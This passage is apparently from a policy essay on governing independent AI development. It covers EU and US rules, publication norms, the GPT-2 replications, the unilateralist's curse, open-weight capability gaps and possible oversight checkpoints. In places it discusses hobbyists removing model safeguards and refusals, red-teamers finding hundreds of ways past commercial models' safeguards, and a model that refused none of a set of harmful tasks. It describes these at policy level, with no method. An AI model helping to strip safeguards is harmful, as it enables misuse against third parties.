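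Fine-tuning took only about 1.3% of the original model's compute, so the independent developer would need about 25 times as much to cross the one-third threshold. Even if they couldn't find out the original model's compute, the substitute threshold would be about five times what they used. They would therefore have no obligations as the provider of a modified model, whether they had made the model more polite or removed its safeguards.

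Covenant AI wouldn't have to assess the change either, because Covenant-72B isn't classed as a model with systemic risk. Providers of models in that class must keep assessing their models' risks, presumably including those from foreseeable modifications. The regulator's only obvious contacts would be the uploader and the site hosting the model.

### Laws that apply to a project of any size

Some laws apply to what an individual does with AI, however small the model. The newest is the EU's ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026.

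Releasing a system intended to produce such material is illegal. It's also illegal to release one if people could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it without significant technical changes, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. An open-source licence is no defence. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests safeguards such as removing dangerous training data, teaching a model to refuse and filtering its output, and takes into account that a developer has less control after an open-source release.

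The ban could affect people who used to share models of celebrities on Civitai. But it applies to AI systems, and it isn't entirely clear when a file of model parameters without a program to run it counts as one. The ban also doesn't stop developers from building the underlying ability to generate images.

The ban on using these systems probably doesn't cover a person who makes such an image privately, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. They could still be committing a crime. The Parliament and Council note that the ban doesn't prevent criminal prosecution or stop victims from using national laws that protect their privacy, dignity and image. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

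Privacy law can apply earlier, while a developer is collecting training data. The AI Act leaves the EU's data protection rules in place, and these have no minimum model size. They exempt purely personal activities, but someone who trains a model on strangers' posts and releases it publicly would have trouble using that exemption.

Copyright law applies to anyone who copies protected work, so an owner can sue an individual as well as a company, though few would sue someone with no money. EU law lets people copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the owner has opted out. Research organisations have a separate exception that applies even when the owner has opted out, so an independent researcher may have to exclude material that a university could use.

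These laws give people good reasons not to abuse others' images, data or work. They are much less useful against a model that makes a dangerous task easier, because its developer may have broken no law by the time somebody else misuses it.

### No review before an experiment

None of the AI laws described above generally requires an AI experiment to be reviewed before it starts. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Other EU laws still apply to the excluded work, but the AI Act doesn't create a committee to approve it.

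The EU's notification requirement at 10²⁵ FLOP comes closest, because developers are supposed to estimate their compute before the main training run and may have to notify the Commission before it finishes, though they don't need permission to continue. In California, a person can become a frontier developer by starting to train a large enough model, but they don't have to publish a report until they release it.

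A hobbyist in Germany who wants to edit a bacterium's genes must work in a licensed laboratory, but needs no permission under the AI Act to fine-tune a model that helps design bacteria. For most fine-tuning that's reasonable, since reviewing every hobby project would take enormous work and find very little. But the rare project that an expert would have wanted to stop doesn't need permission either.

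The rules have even less effect on research into better training methods. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers don't have to count compute spent on experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. Someone who publishes a more efficient method without releasing a model has no duties under the general-purpose rules, because they haven't put a model on the market. This is true even if the method lets other people train far more capable models while staying below the thresholds.

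## Do publication norms bind researchers without an employer?

For new training methods, and for many small models and datasets, publication norms are often the only thing that might make a developer hold something back. Employers, journals and conferences normally enforce these norms. An employer can require approval for a release and dismiss someone who goes ahead without it, while a journal or conference can refuse a paper. People who seem reckless may also find it harder to get jobs, grants or collaborators.

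An independent researcher can upload a model to Hugging Face, or put a dataset on a personal website, without asking an employer, a journal or a conference. The host has rules but usually enforces them after the upload. Reputation is harder to escape, though how much it restrains researchers depends on what they want. A scandal could do serious harm to a student hoping to work at an AI company, but it would do very little to an anonymous uploader and might even help someone whose audience enjoys controversy.

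### Conference and preprint rules

NeurIPS (2026), one of the leading AI research conferences, asks authors in its Code of Ethics to consider how people could use their work to cause harm. It also asks them to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct. The conference doesn't accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

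Under the code, authors who study human participants should follow their institution's review process, but those without one can use an informal equivalent, such as a review by their peers. This is practical, although a researcher's friends are unlikely to be as strict as an institutional review board.

If a NeurIPS reviewer flags a possible ethical problem, a separate group of ethics reviewers comments on the paper and suggests changes. The power to reject it lies with the conference's organisers, but NeurIPS describes this as rare and has in past cases invited authors to revise and resubmit their papers. For violations of the code, the organisers can withdraw a published paper, restrict the author's future participation and warn related conferences. They can also inform the author's home institution, which has no effect on a researcher without one.

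Timing is a bigger limitation. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before review, so a paper and its model could have been public for months before an ethics reviewer sees them. The conference can deny the authors some prestige, but it can't undo the release.

Many AI papers appear first on arXiv, a free website for research that hasn't been peer reviewed. In 2026 arXiv tightened its rules at least three times, largely because of AI-generated papers. Since 21 January, first-time posters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Jones (2026). A university email address used to be enough. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. In October, arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month.

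In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The site received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. Submissions rose again to about 42,000 in October despite the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

These three rules are about quality and workload. An endorser should check that a paper suits its subject area, but doesn't have to read it in detail or consider whether the result is dangerous. Someone who can't find an endorser can still put the paper on their own website.

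### The GPT-2 replications

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a blog post that set out the case for releasing the full model, quotes OpenAI's concern that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss what to do.

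That June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy describes himself as a self-taught student with no funding, who spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google donated the expensive part, time on its AI chips, without a rigorous application process. Google could have asked what he intended to do with the finished model, but he doesn't mention being asked.

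Leahy initially argued that releasing the model might help people learn to cope with misinformation. He invited readers to change his mind and spent an hour talking to OpenAI staff, who didn't persuade him. Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, did persuade him. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before that happened. Leahy kept the model private, although he still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself.

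Leahy gave up little by withholding his model. In an *Addendum* to his first essay, he acknowledged that his copy performed significantly worse than the original. It was weaker than even the small version OpenAI had already released. He called his decision mostly symbolic, and he had also published his code and some smaller models. His restraint is encouraging, but it is therefore weak evidence of what a student would do with a model that worked.

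In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy that came much closer to OpenAI's results. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argues that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, and that if two students with no experience of language models could do it, so could many other people. They also thought that releasing the model would help defenders, because similar models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Google had donated the computing time for this copy too, worth about $50,000, while making clear that this wasn't an endorsement. The students had tried several times to contact OpenAI about technical details, without success.

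The two students were at Brown University, and two researchers there also put their names to the post. Belonging to an institution does little to enforce a norm that the people in charge disagree with.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at about $20 by 2024, although that was roughly the cost for the smallest version. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, later compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

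### The unilateralist's curse

Leahy's decision made little difference to whether the public got a copy of GPT-2, because the Brown students published theirs two months later. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is likely to happen often, even if everyone means well.

Suppose several people could each release the same model, and each will do so if they think it would benefit the world. The true value of release, V, is negative, so nobody should release it. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, so a person wrongly releases the model if their error is greater than −V, which makes their estimate positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each person makes this mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V).

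If N people decide independently, and each has a probability p of wrongly releasing the model, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5%, that is 64% for 20 people and over 99% for 100. To get the risk for 100 people down to 5%, each person would have to make the mistake only about once in 2,000 such decisions.

The problem in this model is that the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Nobody is selfish, and the errors aren't biased towards optimism. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

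The Brown students' argument that many people could copy GPT-2 is a good reason to doubt that withholding it would work. But having so many people able to copy a model also makes the unilateralist's curse severe, and their number grows as training gets cheaper.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They suggest several ways to follow it:

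- People can share their information and arguments before anyone acts. This doesn't always produce agreement, and it may be unwise when the information itself is dangerous.
- Each person can ask what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. In one version of the model, someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but in a group of four each person should wait for an estimate of at least 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error.
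- People can defer to a law, an established custom or a majority vote, even if they privately disagree. If they can't communicate, each can act only if they think a majority would approve.

Leahy's behaviour resembled a mixture of these. He asked for arguments, then followed a norm while still doubting that it made sense for GPT-2. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this kind of deference is "comply in action, defy in thought". However, all of these remedies rely on people who want to do good and realise that others face the same choice, so they don't restrain someone who releases a model for money or fun.

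### Correlated judgements and mistaken silence

The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but AI developers read many of the same papers and forums. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge in a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that real people's information probably overlaps. If 100 people fell into ten groups whose members always agreed, the risk at p = 5% would be 40% instead of over 99%. If all 100 always agreed, it would be 5%. The headline figures are therefore probably too high for a close community. But if everyone makes the same mistake, neither a discussion nor a vote will catch it.

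*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. A perfectly rational person would realise that their choice matters only if everyone else stays silent, and that the others' silence may be a sign against releasing. They would therefore sometimes hold back even when their own judgement favoured release. In the post's example, 15 people each judge correctly 75% of the time whether a paper is harmful or beneficial. Both kinds of paper are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A rational person who thinks the paper is beneficial should publish it only about 15% of the time. The table shows what the model implies for the group.

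| How the 15 people decide | Someone publishes a harmful paper | Nobody publishes a beneficial paper |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for the others' likely views | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Rational caution more than halves the first risk but also loses nearly a fifth of the good papers. Voting reduces that risk much further and avoids most of the loss. However, independent developers would find it hard to hold a vote, since they may not know who else is working on the same thing.

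Withholding information can also be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually helped the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this, but suggest that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also think that scholars in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, so the unilateralist’s curse may have corrected a worse problem. Modern science rewards people for publishing first, which makes excessive silence less likely.

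The 2013 version also raises the worry that conformity could help groups that are already powerful. A norm against releasing AI models would leave the best ones with the companies that trained them, which have commercial reasons to favor the norm. A vote among people able to train such models would also exclude nearly everyone the models affect. This is a good argument for letting outsiders help set the norm, but it doesn't make a dangerous release any safer. When the risk is unclear, waiting for a while usually makes sense, because a developer can publish a model later but can't recall every copy once it's out.

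### Two releases that critics reviewed afterwards

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI research, released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on over three million threads from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. He then had the model post more than 30,000 messages on the board without telling its users that a machine had written them. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher in Australia, objected that the experiment would never have passed an ethics board, but Kilcher didn't need approval from one.

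Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote an open letter, signed by over 300 people, condemning what Kilcher had done. The letter accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, and objected mainly to the deceptive posts. It also acknowledged that AI researchers lacked agreed norms for releasing models, which made it harder to say which rule Kilcher had broken. Kilcher called the project a prank.

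The other case, which involved no provocation, was LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. LAION, a German non-profit that relies heavily on volunteers, released it in March 2022, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries appeared to link to child sexual abuse images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion links. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and the Stanford researchers.

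Conference review hadn't prevented this. The paper describing LAION-5B won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2022, a year before Thiel's report. About one in 1.8 million entries was suspected, so reviewers were very unlikely to come across one by chance. Finding them took specialised tools and help from organisations that can lawfully handle such material. LAION could have sought that help before the release, and a host or funder could have required it to.

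Openness also helped, since Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public. If a company had collected the same links privately, the public might never have learned of the problem. But the original dataset was available for 21 months, and withdrawing it didn't delete other people's copies or undo the training of models that had used it.

### When publishing helps defenders

The Brown students compared releasing their model to publishing a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this comparison can mislead. Publishing a software flaw often improves security because the software's maker can write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Attackers may well have found the flaw anyway.

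Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary human habits, which are much harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. People can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise one another. Software might detect a fake voice, but it could require monitoring private calls and could flag many innocent ones. Attackers can also train their models to evade a detector, especially if it is public.

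Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and can use it, whether defenders would have found it without help, and whether a good defence exists that people can easily adopt. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases". They leave out the wider benefits of open science, which could outweigh this harm.

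A publication most helps people who can use it but couldn't have discovered its contents themselves. Who these people are depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea mainly helps experts, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who can't afford the training. Leahy published his code but kept his largest model. If the model had worked well, this would mainly have held back people without much computing power.

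Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common argument that a release is harmless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible norm, but an independent developer who expects others to publish anyway has little incentive to follow it.

OpenAI ran a practical test of this kind in 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added little to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. These results helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss. Such a test is a much better guide than guesswork to what attackers would gain, but this one didn't measure any benefit to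 defenders. It also illustrates Shevlane and Dafoe's concern. If every developer compares a new model only with those already available, each release can look harmless while the public's access to dangerous capabilities steadily grows.

Another 2025 experiment suggests that developers can make a release safer for everyone who builds on it. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge, and showed no noticeable loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. But a hobbyist who fine-tuned one of these models would start with the protection, whether or not they cared about publication norms.

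## How much risk does independent capability work add?

Some hobbyists ignore publication norms. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk of their releases, meaning the extra harm they make possible beyond what released models and published research already allow. If a company has already published an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a hobbyist's version changes very little.

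Many projects make a capability available sooner than it would otherwise have been. If misuse of the capability causes harm h per month, and someone else would have released it t months later, the project adds roughly h × t of harm. The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 came out about three months before OpenAI released the original, so it could only have added about three months of misuse. h is probably highest at the start, when defenders have had no time to prepare. If nobody else would ever have released the capability, t has no obvious limit.

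### Why the added risk may be small

Independent developers have so little computing power that even Covenant-72B, their largest joint effort, is years behind the leading models. Someone looking for a dangerous model has much more capable ones to choose from.

Most independent projects modify an existing model. Alibaba's Qwen models alone are the basis for more than 170,000 others, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn report. Few modified models are widely used. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the summer report, says that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Low use makes widespread accidental harm less likely, but someone planning deliberate harm needs to download a model only once.

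Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, makes a related argument from the lack of visible damage after the release of a capable open model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusual hacking ability. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considered GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, equally capable. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that a leak of Mythos would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without a sudden jump in risk.

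After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" had been the right word for what was coming. A couple of months without a catastrophe is weak evidence. Attackers don't usually announce which model they used, and a rise in disclosures could mean that defenders are finding more flaws, that criminals are, or both.

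The best-documented harm from models that hobbyists have modified is sexual imagery. In 2025, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable image models that imitated identifiable people, nearly all of them women. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. The hobbyists' modifications add most of this harm, because an unmodified image model can't reproduce a private person who wasn't in its training data. There is much less public evidence that modified models have contributed to major cyberattacks or biological harm.

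### How far behind are open-weight models?

Independent capability work could add more risk if the models available to independent developers trail the best closed models by only a few months, because a hobbyist could then start with a very capable model for free.

Several groups measured the gap between open and closed models in 2026. Epoch AI combined many tests into one index of general ability and later made a version for cybersecurity, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at how long a task models can handle, and Hugging Face used a general ranking called AI World. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match closed models'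 earlier scores.

| Measurement | Date | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, in Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 | November 2026 | General ability | 2 to 5 months |
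| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

How far open models lag depends partly on the subject. They seem to be further behind on hacking than on general tests, and they were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. If so, most of the gaps in the table are too small.

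The groups also count time differently. AISI compares the release dates of two similar models, while Mantell and Stewart count back from the day of measurement, which gives a larger number if the open model has been out for a while. Mozilla and Hugging Face both promote open AI, so they have some interest in a small gap.

It's unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of 6–10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI's general figure rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

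Open models seem to be catching up, based on Mozilla's numbers. The length of task that models can complete doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Open models lag by 4.4 months, which is 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, so closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long. If both rates continued, the gap would disappear in about 11 months, although trends this short often don't last.

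All of these gaps describe models that companies released. The risk an independent developer adds to such a model depends heavily on how well the original was protected. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Publishing a version of GLM-5.2 without refusals would therefore add almost no risk, but doing the same with an effectively protected model could add a great deal.

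### Falling costs and permanent copies

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of getting a given benchmark score from AI falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

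These costs are for using a model, not training one, and Roodman and Bye warn against treating them as exact. A reader, Nils Lehr, suggested that part of the fall reflects AI companies selling at a loss. That matters less to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, since they don't get that subsidy.

Existing models become more dangerous as they get cheaper to use, even if nobody modifies them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. If that cost fell 13-fold in a year, it would be about $77. Lambert points out that finding such a flaw is only one step, and that an attacker would still need to get people to visit a malicious website.

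Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that developers lose these options once people have downloaded the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. If that gap is four to seven months, an independent project that made a capability public three months early would use up much of it. Few projects could currently do this for general ability, because they would need to get ahead of the companies they depend on. It's more plausible for a narrow skill, where a specialist with good data might succeed.

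### Hands-on skill in biology

Biology has had a similar debate for longer. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper by Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, argues that warnings about amateur bioweapons focus too much on information and materials and overlook tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to write down.

Some of these skills are physical. When a biology group in Manchester compared home-made and commercial machines for copying DNA, members found that the hardest part was moving the samples into a gel with a pipette. Experienced users said it had taken them weeks to learn. Other tacit knowledge comes from specialists working together. One student in an international synthetic biology competition had hoped to learn laboratory work during the project but gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time.

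Even expert publications leave out important skills. Kathleen Vogel interviewed the scientists who made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. She found that one crucial preparation step was among the hardest and relied on craft-like skill that their published protocols didn't mention. Someone with the paper and the DNA could easily have failed to make the virus.

Two political scientists, Mukunda and Oye, argued in 2009 that synthetic biology was trying to make tacit knowledge unnecessary. The 2014 paper replies that standard parts don't remove the need for expertise, since aircraft have standard parts too and most people still couldn't build one. But it also recognises that this need offers less protection the more the field succeeds in making biology into engineering.

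Later evidence mostly supports the paper on difficult work. In the summer of 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI chatbots completed the main sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's, so it can't rule out a larger effect now. Beginners with a good kit can do simple work, as the *New Yorker* writer's weekend with E. coli showed.

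### What replaces that skill in AI

Training a good model takes plenty of tacit skill, as Consilience's poor first run showed, and so does using a published biology method. Readers of the method must still learn the technique, but someone who downloads a finished model gets its abilities without needing to know how to train one.

| | DIY biology | Independent AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Physical supplies | Organisms, reagents and often DNA for each experiment | A computer, which people can rent by the hour |
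| Visibility | Suppliers or other laboratory members may notice | Public uploads are easy to see, private changes are not |
| Reversibility | People can destroy a culture, but not an organism that has spread | Nobody can recall every copy |
| Participants | A few thousand people on the main mailing list | Over 3 million public models on Hugging Face, from an unknown number of people |

The comparison with biology works best for visibility, because a person who works alone and publishes nothing is hard to notice in either field. It also works for the worst outcomes, since an engineered microbe that spreads is as hard to recall as a released model. It works badly for supplies. A biologist needs new materials for each experiment, so suppliers have repeated chances to refuse, while someone with a downloaded model and a suitable computer needs nothing more from anyone.

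Hardware still limits what people can run at home. On a general index, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. This protection is temporary. In 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

Users may also need their own skills, depending on what they want to do. A model can explain a biological procedure, but someone still has to carry it out, so most of the 2014 argument still applies. Hacking happens on computers, so an AI agent can attempt many of the steps itself. A modified model is therefore more likely to help an amateur hacker than an amateur bioweapons maker, even though the bioweapons maker could do far more damage.

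### What would be lost with less independent work

Outsiders find problems that companies miss or don't mention. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. Researchers can do some of this work on closed models, but AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to model weights.

People disagree more about whether open models help defenders overall. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Both could be right, since a technology company with its own security engineers can use a new defensive tool much more easily than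 a hospital can.

Independent work also serves people whom large companies neglect. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. He also describes a model that runs offline on East African farmers' phones and diagnoses diseased cassava plants. The broadcaster is an institution, so it is better evidence of the benefits of open AI than of unaffiliated work, but individuals can also adapt models for small groups.

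The evidence that independent projects train newcomers is mostly anecdotal. Connor Leahy, the student who copied GPT-2, later co-founded EleutherAI, which has contributed to research on making open models safer. Nobody seems to have counted how many safety researchers started this way, or how many would have entered the field another way.

A final argument is that independent work keeps a few companies from controlling AI. For a 2026 Decentralization Research Center report, Vance-Law and Bligen drew on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives. They found working alternatives almost everywhere except in chip manufacturing and the largest training runs. Independent developers can therefore give people more choice about how to use AI, but they have so far done little to spread the power to build the most capable models.

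Vance-Law and Bligen also found that most of the alternatives have little to do with the safety debate about leading models. A cassava model, for example, is of no use to a hacker. Much of the benefit therefore comes from projects with little serious risk. The difficult trade-offs mainly involve powerful general models, whose weights are useful to both safety researchers and attackers.

### Which projects carry most of the risk

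Serious harm is probably most likely to come from someone publishing a modified version of a very capable general model, especially if they have improved its hacking or biology skills or removed effective safeguards. The work is cheap, the original developer has supplied most of the capability, and anyone can copy the result.

Published methods and tools come next, such as a cheaper way to train models or software that makes an agent better at long attacks. One of these could add more risk than thousands of fine-tuned models, but it's hard to predict which. Home experiments with dangerous pathogens are less likely to succeed, though the worst outcome would be more severe. Training new models from scratch over the internet adds little risk as long as the results remain years behind the leading models.

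Ranking projects by the harm they have already done would instead put models that imitate real people first, because they have hurt many individuals even though they can't cause a catastrophe.

The order of the first two categories is very uncertain. Most of the evidence on modified general models comes from tests of what the models can do, and there are few records of what people have done with them. If companies keep releasing powerful models that refuse almost nothing, removing safeguards will add little risk, and new methods and tools may matter more. If companies start releasing models with protections that survive ordinary fine-tuning, a hobbyist who finds a way around them could add much more risk than a hobbyist who removes safeguards today. It is much safer to conclude that the great majority of independent projects add almost no serious risk, because they are small, narrow or no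 more capable than what people can already download.

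## What oversight could reach independent AI work?

Since most independent projects are harmless, good oversight would stop or delay a few of them and leave the rest alone. Four imaginary projects make it easier to compare proposals:

- A crowdfunded campaign asks the public for $50,000 to train a new coding model on rented GPUs. At $4 an hour per GPU, that buys nearly as much computing as Pluralis-8B used.
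- A home hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model on a gaming GPU to make it better at finding software flaws, removes its refusals and uploads it to Hugging Face.
- A permissionless run brings strangers together to train a large model for token rewards, as Covenant-72B did.
- An agent user pays an AI company for agents that look for cheaper ways to train models, then posts whatever they find.

None of these people has an employer or a public funder who could insist on a review.

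### What makes a DNA supplier a good checkpoint

DNA synthesis screening is the best model for a checkpoint that works no matter who funds the research, at least if Congress extends it to every supplier, as Senate bill S. 3741 would. The supplier knows exactly which sequence the customer wants, can compare it with known hazards, and can refuse the order before the customer has anything dangerous. It can repeat this check with each new order.

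No AI business has all of these advantages. A company that rents out GPUs can refuse a customer before training starts, but it usually knows only who is paying, for how many GPUs and for how long. A model host can examine the finished model, but only after training, and each user needs to download it only once. A company that sells access to AI agents comes closest, because it handles the content of every request and can refuse the next one.

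AI also has no equivalent of the list of dangerous sequences. A screener can match an order against the genome of a known virus, but nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at its parameters, so someone has to test it.

### Conditions set by funders and crowdfunding sites

A crowdfunding site could ask each AI campaign what its model should be able to do, which model it starts from, who will test it and whether the parameters will be public. Kickstarter already reviews AI projects and asks about their training data, so a few more questions would add little work. Staff could send the rare worrying answer to an outside expert and hold the money until the expert was satisfied. Private grant-makers could do the same.

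Conditions on funding would suit the crowdfunded campaign, because the site could act before any training began. They might also affect the permissionless run if the organiser's investors imposed similar conditions. The home hobbyist and the agent user fund their own work, so no funder has influence over them.

Crowdfunding sites would struggle to pay for much expert review. Experiment's 8% fee on its median successful campaign of $3,105 comes to about $248, which might buy an hour or two of a specialist's time. A charitable fund could pay for reviews of the difficult cases.

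A campaign could also move to a site with looser rules, or collect donations directly as Unstable Diffusion did. That would be less likely if several sites asked the same questions. Given Coast Runner's antitrust suit, sites should coordinate carefully, though agreeing on questions is probably safer than agreeing on whom to refuse.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies could check who rents large amounts of computing power, as banks must check who their customers are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to oversee AI through its hardware and sorts them by how close they are to working. Billing records are the most practical. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected. A customer check would add the customer's identity, the people behind any company and the stated purpose.

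The usual objection is privacy. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, the company would only count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. This would intrude only modestly on privacy, but the company would learn almost nothing about what the customer is making.

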